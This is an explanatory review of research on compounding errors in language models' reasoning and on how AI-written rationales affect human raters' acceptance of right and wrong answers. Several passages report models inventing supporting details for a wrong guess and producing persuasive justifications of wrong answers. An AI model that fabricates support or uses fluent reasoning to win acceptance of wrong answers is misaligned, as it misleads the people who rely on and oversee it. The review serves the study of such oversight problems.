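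A broader version of the argument is that people expect to learn from whatever description they hear. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, the effect weakened when the experimenters reworded the scenarios to remove uncertainty about what the person knew, and when participants could learn how the scenario worked. The argument fits separate evaluation well, because each group hears a different description and may learn something different from it. It fits the Istanbul forecasters less well than it fits a jury, since asking about an invasion of Poland isn't claiming that one will happen.

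Even in separate evaluation, detail is evidence only if people who know the truth are more likely to provide it. Suppose the guessing witnesses become bolder but no more accurate, and 60 of them now give detailed descriptions, the same number as among witnesses with a clear view.

| How confident a juror should be | Guessers seldom give detail | Guessers give detail as often as the others |
|---|---|---|
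| In the colour, after hearing only the colour | 52% | 65% |
| In the colour, after a detailed description | 90% | 65% |
| In everything, after a detailed description | 87% | 55% |

In the last column, the detail gives the juror no reason to trust the witness about the colour, so the longer claim is less likely to be true than the shorter one, even when separate jurors judge them. Raters are in the same position if a language model is as likely to produce detailed working for a wrong answer as for a right one.

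## How errors accumulate in a language model's chain of thought

Even a rater who multiplies probabilities correctly needs to know which ones to multiply. The simplest model gives every step the same chance e of being wrong, whatever happened in the other steps, and treats any error as fatal. The chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is then

success = (1 − e)^n.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in slides for a 2023 debate to argue that autoregressive language models are doomed. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. If every token had a 0.1% chance of making the answer permanently wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

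The same formula also supports a much more hopeful conclusion, that a small gain in single-step accuracy can let a model complete far longer chains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to a level s. If each step is right with probability p, the answer is ln(s) / ln(p). At 99% accuracy the chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point allows a chain ten times as long. LeCun's argument works only if e can't fall fast enough to offset the length of the answers people want.

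Both conclusions assume that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation, and their experiments show that accuracy is not constant.

### Measuring accuracy over many steps

One experiment tested models on a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and at first they had to answer without a chain of thought.

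All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so earlier errors in the total don't explain this decline.

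The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they were still prone to self-conditioning.

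Self-conditioning seems to make compounding worse, but it begins only after a mistake, so it doesn't change the chance that every step is right. Once a chain has one error, it is likely to have several, and the model is less likely to recover.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, and the system also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model began its thinking afresh each turn. Removing earlier turns' thinking would not help within a single chain of thought, where earlier errors remain in the text.

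Thinking also let models do much longer calculations. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

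The rater can't apply that rate to a physics solution. A lookup and an addition are far easier than most steps in a derivation. A model can also add numbers in any order, so it can split the work into independent parts. On the hard physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, models newer than these made a false step in 45% of their solutions.

### Why errors cluster

The rater's twenty steps, each 95% likely to be right, give a 36% chance of an error-free solution if errors are independent. But some problems are harder for a model than others. Suppose that in half of all problems each step is 99% likely to be right, and in the other half 91%. The average is still 95%, but the chance of twenty correct steps is 82% for easy problems and 15% for hard ones, or 48% overall. The overall chance is higher than 36% because the errors are concentrated in the hard problems.

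A rater who checks the steps as she reads should also become more confident in the ones still to come. If the first ten steps are right, there is a 70% chance that the problem is an easy one, so the eleventh step is about 96.6% likely to be right. The model appears to become more reliable as it goes along, although its accuracy per step on any given problem stays the same.

Errors can also cluster because later steps defend an earlier guess. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources. They varied how long the models reasoned and told most of the models to answer only when sure. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many tokens.

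Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, one of the three question sets, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. Grok-3 mini was one of the exceptions. It made fewer errors with more reasoning, mostly because it declined more questions.

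Zhao and colleagues read reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then produced supporting details, such as a claim to remember the official list, and ended up "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

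They also found that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later when measured in tokens. The text after the wrong answer grew most, and there the model often repeated the answer and invented support for it.

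The analysis of fabricated details covers only one fairly small model, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. But it does show why a rater shouldn't treat agreement between steps as independent confirmation. Five details that a model produced to support a guess are no more reliable than the guess. The questions also asked for facts, and further reasoning can't recover a fact the model hasn't learned, though it can expose a mistake in a derivation.

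### Errors that never reach the answer

The formula also assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, which is far from true of reasoning traces. *ReasoningFlow*, which maps how the steps in a trace depend on one another, found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Many were in lines of reasoning that the model had abandoned. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and the remaining 14.4% contributed to a wrong one.

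A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the error rate per step, e, by the share of errors that make the final answer wrong. If that share is one in seven, a 5% error rate becomes an effective rate of about 0.7%. The table applies this adjustment to the rater's twenty steps.

| Assumption about errors | Every step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all fatal | 36% | 36% |
| Half the problems easy and half hard, all errors fatal | 48% | 48% |
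| Independent, one in seven fatal | 36% | 87% |
| Half easy and half hard, one in seven fatal | 48% | 87% |

The chance of a correct answer depends much more on whether errors matter than on whether they cluster. But 87% would be too high for most finished solutions. A full trace includes false starts, and errors in those do no harm once the model abandons them. A twenty-step solution without the false starts has a larger share of steps that support the answer, so a larger share of its errors should make the answer wrong. A long trace that contains a short argument may therefore deserve more confidence than a shorter solution in which every step is needed.

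A chain of thought can contain an error and still reach the right answer. *GRACE* describes two ways this happened. In one, the model partly identified a mistake and adjusted its conclusion in a later step. In the other, it relied on something learned in training instead of the text it was supposed to reason from, and what it had learned happened to agree with the correct answer. *GRACE* counts such a step as an error because the text doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. This is one reason so many of its flawed traces (49.5%) still ended in the right answer.

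A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues measured how often right answers came with flawed reasoning, and newer estimates vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Among the right answers, the share with flawed reasoning was 50% for Mistral-7B, 55% for Llama-3-8B and 69% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Across question types, the share was highest, averaging 68%, for questions that require a model to combine several facts. One suggested explanation for Qwen's high rate is that it writes longer chains, which have more room for errors.

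In the physics set, only 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) came with a false step. The models tested on physics were much stronger than the small models, but the methods also differed. Reviewers of the physics solutions looked for a first false step, while the small-model figures are based on how many traces scored below 0.8 on a scale devised for the purpose, and would change with a different cut-off.

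These figures give the chance that a solution with the right answer is flawed, whereas the 49.5% in *GRACE* is the chance that a flawed solution reaches the right answer. A rater who has found an error needs a figure like the 49.5%, and a rater who has checked that the answer is right but hasn't read the working needs a figure like the 16%.

### Testing for a constant failure rate

Researchers have also looked for compounding errors in how often AI agents complete long tasks. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

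Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the independent-error model with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

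If an agent's chance of success after time t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its half-life, it falls to 80% when t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

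The ratio has been lower for stronger models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below are METR's, as reported on a forum in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Agent, on METR's original tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
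| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The result for Opus 4.5 alone would not be enough to reject the model. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of these measurements, puts the lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. That figure would make the ratio 0.25, and a slightly longer 80% horizon would raise it to the predicted 0.32. But all four ratios are below the prediction, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

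Newer figures for Opus 4.5 narrow the gap but don't close it. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. A METR researcher later gave 42 minutes as the 80% horizon of what he took to be the same model, which makes the ratio 0.13. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's fell by the full 20% and its 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.16, about half the predicted value. Results for the strongest recent models can't show whether the gap remains, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

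### How mixed difficulty can produce the low ratio

A low ratio doesn't show that the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours, and that the failure rate is constant within each kind.

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
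| 27 minutes | 54% | 98% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |

These are the original figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks bring the success rate down to 80% at a short task length. Once tasks take a few hours, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so any further drop comes from the easy ones, where success falls slowly. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could hide a constant failure rate.

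Real tasks seem to vary this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all six would have the same result only 3% of the time.

It is much harder to say how far the variation lowers the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar statistical model gave 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences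 in difficulty. Few of the longest tasks have measured human times.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, in which a parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls over time. For most agents k was about 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But that doesn't follow if tasks differ in difficulty, for the same reason that the rater's eleventh step looked safer than her first.

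Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that, with the type of curve METR fits, some mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce any ratio of a quarter or less. The same curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. Zhao proposes using repeated attempts to tell these cases apart. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes at a task are exactly as likely as one success at a task that is twice as long and equally difficult per minute, however much difficulty varies between tasks. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes should be as likely as one success at a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the equivalent task should be less than twice as long.

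When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models on the original suite and, in the main analysis, for nine of the ten strongest on the larger suite. When he used only tasks with measured human times, they suggested a rising rate for none of those ten. The paper is a preprint by one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, and the test depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. The evidence doesn't yet establish whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

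A rising rate could mean that errors compound, as they did when models conditioned on their own mistakes. It could also mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily after that. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours.

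All of this is only indirect evidence about errors in a written rationale. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR scores whether the agent completed them, not whether each statement along the way was true. An agent can run a faulty line of code, see an error message and fix it, but a model that makes an error in a physics derivation may get no such signal, and the rater may not either. The rater also can't convert a 27-minute horizon at 80% reliability into an error rate for her twenty steps, because the horizon doesn't show how many lines of reasoning a 27-minute task involves.

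## Whether showing the reasoning makes people accept wrong answers

A rater who can't find an error in a derivation still has to decide whether to accept its answer. The derivation might help her tell right answers from wrong ones, or it might just make her more willing to accept both. Several recent experiments test this by showing some people a model's answer alone and others the answer with a rationale. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance.

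A rationale that increases overreliance can still be useful if it increases acceptance of right answers by more. One therefore needs both changes, and the difference between them:

gain = change in acceptance of right answers − change in acceptance of wrong answers.

Rationales are persuasive if they make people accept more answers overall, and informative if they raise acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. They can be both. If they raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten points each, they are persuasive but not informative, as we would expect when the rationales for wrong answers look as good as those for right ones.

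### Working out the gain

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, they saw a prepared response from a supposed AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Half the responses included a paragraph of explanation, and half included links to sources. The researchers asked participants not to search the web, so without links they had little way to check an answer.

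| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6, so the increase was 6.4 points larger for right answers. With sources, it raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7, so the increase was 2.2 points smaller for right answers. On average, the increase was about 2 points larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, but there is no good evidence that they made people better or worse at telling right answers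 from wrong ones.

The paper also reports a highly significant finding that explanations made participants more accurate when Theta was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With only two possible answers, this follows from agreeing with Theta more often, and it doesn't mean that participants had become worse at spotting errors.

When participants saw the answer alone, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed.

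Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, which is close to direct evidence that participants found them equally good. The researchers had produced both kinds by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) describes how models justify wrong answers, often by reframing the question or selecting details that favour the answer. Explanations also made people less curious. When responses had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

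Links to sources did help. When answers came without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, significantly widening the gap between the two by 16.2 points. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although people who open links may also be more careful in general.

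People's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the gain because it depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a rationale raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten percentage points each. If the model is right 80 times out of 100, people accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so their score on two-choice questions rises by six. If the model is right 20 times out of 100, their score falls by six. Someone asking a reliable model everyday questions may well benefit from trusting it more, but a rater's job includes finding the wrong answers.

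### Problems that readers can't solve

Palod and colleagues studied how rationales affect people's judgments when they can't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants would know enough to follow an explanation but not to solve the problem. The model got four of the eight right, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25 people.

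| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the table, every kind of rationale widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full trace widened it by 14.8 points, about as much as the arguments for and against did (14.6). Only the argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion of "persuasive but not informative", or its claim that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

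Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among participants who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the higher figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, the rationales must have given participants some of the knowledge they lacked.

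The figures are too imprecise to establish a benefit either. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Even if those judgements are independent, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 19 points in either direction, larger than any change in the table. The main text includes no significance tests.

Participants in the trace group also said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. From the published percentages one can work out how many answers they accepted in each case:

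| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. Almost all of their success in telling right answers from wrong ones came from traces they found unhelpful. Perhaps a confusing or unconvincing trace was a useful warning. But participants said whether a trace was helpful after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

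People found 83% of the arguments for the answer helpful, compared with 56.5% of the traces. The model that gave the answer also produced the trace, but a different model wrote the argument afterwards. So the explanations that people found helpful more often had no connection with how the first model reached its answer.

The effect also seems to depend on what the reader knows. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown the answer alone and 58.9% when also shown a trace. On problems where they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone, 79.2% with a summary and 63.6% with a trace. Few participants can have immediately known the answers to such hard problems, so the second comparison is especially rough.

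### Arguments for and against

The two-sided arguments produced no larger gain than the trace, but the gain came from a different source. Participants who saw the two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as participants who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The trace group accepted 64.5% overall, and its improvement came entirely from accepting more right answers. If this difference is real, a rater who cares most about catching errors would prefer the two-sided arguments.

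Palod and colleagues produced these arguments by asking a model to list reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each side. In their example, the model had evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed slips that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A careful reader could notice that it didn't identify any actual mistake. The case against a wrong answer might identify a real mistake, which would explain why the format helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

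In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing both sides had a less encouraging effect. They had people rate a right and a wrong option for each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right option was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote a two-sentence argument for each option and another against it. The argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs. Judging the options took only common sense, so participants could check the arguments for themselves.

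The table averages the results for the two sets of questions in the study.

| Shown with the option | Right option | Wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Reading an argument for an option made it seem more plausible if it was wrong but less plausible if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may take a defence of something obvious as a hint that it is merely plausible. Showing both arguments lowered ratings of the right options and hardly affected the wrong ones. This narrowed the gap between right and wrong options, whereas showing both arguments had widened it for the exam problems.

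The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters could explain part of these changes. That difference can't explain why the same wrong options averaged 2.84 with an argument for them and 1.91 with an argument against them. Two sentences of argument moved the ratings by almost a full point, even on questions people could answer without help.

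The results may conflict because people already did well on the everyday questions. They had little to learn from an argument, and a clever case against an obvious answer could only mislead them. The exam participants, however, could barely tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with. The questions also differ in that a wrong answer to an integral contains a mistake someone can point out, while people can usually imagine circumstances that make an everyday option more or less likely.

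### Full traces and summaries

Many users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, so it matters whether summaries and full traces affect people differently. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a preregistered experiment with 559 people in the United States. Each participant worked on ten logical reasoning problems like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had to consult an AI model on every problem and could ask it as many questions as they liked. Because the problems were self-contained, participants could in principle check an answer by working it out themselves. The models answered five of the ten problems correctly.

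One group saw only the model's answers, and a second saw each answer with a summary of the model's reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
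| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of rationale would improve scores. The summary raised trust but made no detectable difference to scores. The full trace lowered scores by about 0.7 of a problem. Participants who saw it overestimated their scores the most, but only because they did worse, since all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Participants were only 5 to 7 points out of 100 more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this difference didn't vary significantly between groups.

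The result for summaries is more reliable, because both the summary group and the answer-only group used GPT-5. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third group. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but one model's explanations may have been less clear. The button is another difference, because participants could decide on an answer without seeing the model's.

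These scores also don't separate acceptance of right answers from acceptance of wrong ones. A participant who accepted everything would have scored 5. The full-trace group might have scored lower than the others because they accepted more wrong answers, which would be overreliance, or because they rejected more right ones after struggling through a long trace.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

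A rater may have information that the model lacks, such as what the person who asked the question really wanted. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They judged 40 candidates, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again.

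For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model had the same two facts, the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the model didn't have this score. Participants could therefore partly check the model's advice, though they never learned whether a decision had been right.

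| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, participant knows more | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the model's reasoning raised agreement by only one or two points when participants had the same information as the model, but by about four points when they knew more, even though that was when they had the most reason to disagree. The extra information improved everyone's decisions, but less so for those who saw the reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants rely less on what they knew.

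Their results don't show separately how often participants accepted right and wrong recommendations. The improvement may also have been smaller partly because the reasoning had already made people's decisions slightly more accurate when they knew only what the model knew. And the researchers had a model rewrite the raw reasoning trace before participants saw it, so that it contained only reasons for the recommendation. This would have removed any doubts that might have prompted a reader to disagree.

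Even so, these results fit a pattern in the exam and common-sense studies, where a rationale was more useful to people who knew less. A rationale may help people who can't solve a problem themselves, but lead others to give up a well-founded opinion. None of the experiments was designed to test this across different tasks, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, expert raters can't assume that their knowledge protects them from a persuasive rationale.

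### Separating the effects of a rationale

Adding a rationale makes a response longer and more detailed, and the result usually reads fluently. It also makes the model seem to have put in more effort and gives the reader something to check. When acceptance rises, a comparison with a bare answer can't show which of these changes was responsible. To find out, researchers have to vary length, the number of steps or the kind of flaw separately.

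Chen and colleagues ruled out the wait alone as the reason people agreed more often after reading the brief reasoning. Participants who saw no reasoning waited just as long, watching a message that the AI was thinking.

People may also trust bare answers less than usual when they see them alongside answers with explanations. Everyone in the study by Kim and colleagues saw both kinds, and 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Part of the apparent effect of explanations may therefore be distrust of answers that lacked one. People who only ever see bare answers might accept them more readily. The exam and LSAT studies avoided this problem by using separate groups.

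These experiments don't test for the conjunction fallacy, because participants judged answers and not the combination of an answer and its reasoning. In most of these studies, the models were right exactly half the time, so participants saw far more wrong answers than users of a good model normally would. This makes overreliance easier to measure, but people may behave differently when errors are rare.

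Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, always provided a rationale and varied its features. They gave 68 people six factual questions that didn't require specialist knowledge, so participants could often check the answer against what they knew. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some ended with a statement that the model was certain of its reasoning, some with a statement of doubt, and some with neither.

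Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. An answer with a flawed rationale could still be right. In the published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its rationale places Miami in California. The comparison therefore shows how much a flawed rationale reduces acceptance, not how often people accept wrong answers.

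The closing sentence affected acceptance at least as much as the error did. Participants accepted 96% of answers with a statement of certainty, 91% with no comment and 84% with a statement of doubt. The researchers paired these statements equally often with correct and flawed rationales, so the statements gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound. Such a sentence could help people if a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, but here it only changed how often they accepted the answer.

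Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared at once, after a short delay or only when participants asked for it. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, and the differences weren't significant. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

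## What length, number of steps and type of flaw do to raters

Developers can also change a rationale's length, often just by telling the model to be brief. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how length affects people's confidence in an answer. Their 301 American participants each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

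### Calibration and discrimination

The answers came from three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as high-school physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of each model's confidence, so the models were wrong much more often than usual.

They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option compared with the other options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the explanation but not the model's confidence.

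Steyvers and colleagues compared participants with the model in two ways. One was the calibration gap, the difference between how closely the participants' confidence matched the model's accuracy and how closely the model's own confidence did. The expected calibration error measures each match. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds how far each group's average confidence is from the share of its answers that were right, and averages these distances, giving larger groups more weight.

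The discrimination gap is the difference between how well participants and how well the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure here is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose a rater gives 50 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 30 of them are. She gives another 50 answers a 50% chance, and 20 of those are right. Her ratings are 30 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second, so her calibration error is 20 points. Her AUC is 0.60, counting ties as half. If she adds five points to every rating, her calibration error rises to 25 points, but her AUC stays the same because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

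With ordinary explanations, 122 participants did about as well as this rater at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence contained useful information that participants did not get from the explanations. Participants were also badly calibrated. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their calibration error was about 29 percentage points, and with ordinary explanations it came mainly from overconfidence. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

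### The same answers with longer explanations

The other 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. The researchers gave the model no instruction about length for long explanations and told it to use as few words as possible for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The median length ranged across models from 64 to 115 words for long explanations and from 24 to 34 for short ones, and was 9 for the third version.

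Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long, with strong evidence for both differences. But the AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two. Longer explanations therefore raised confidence in right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

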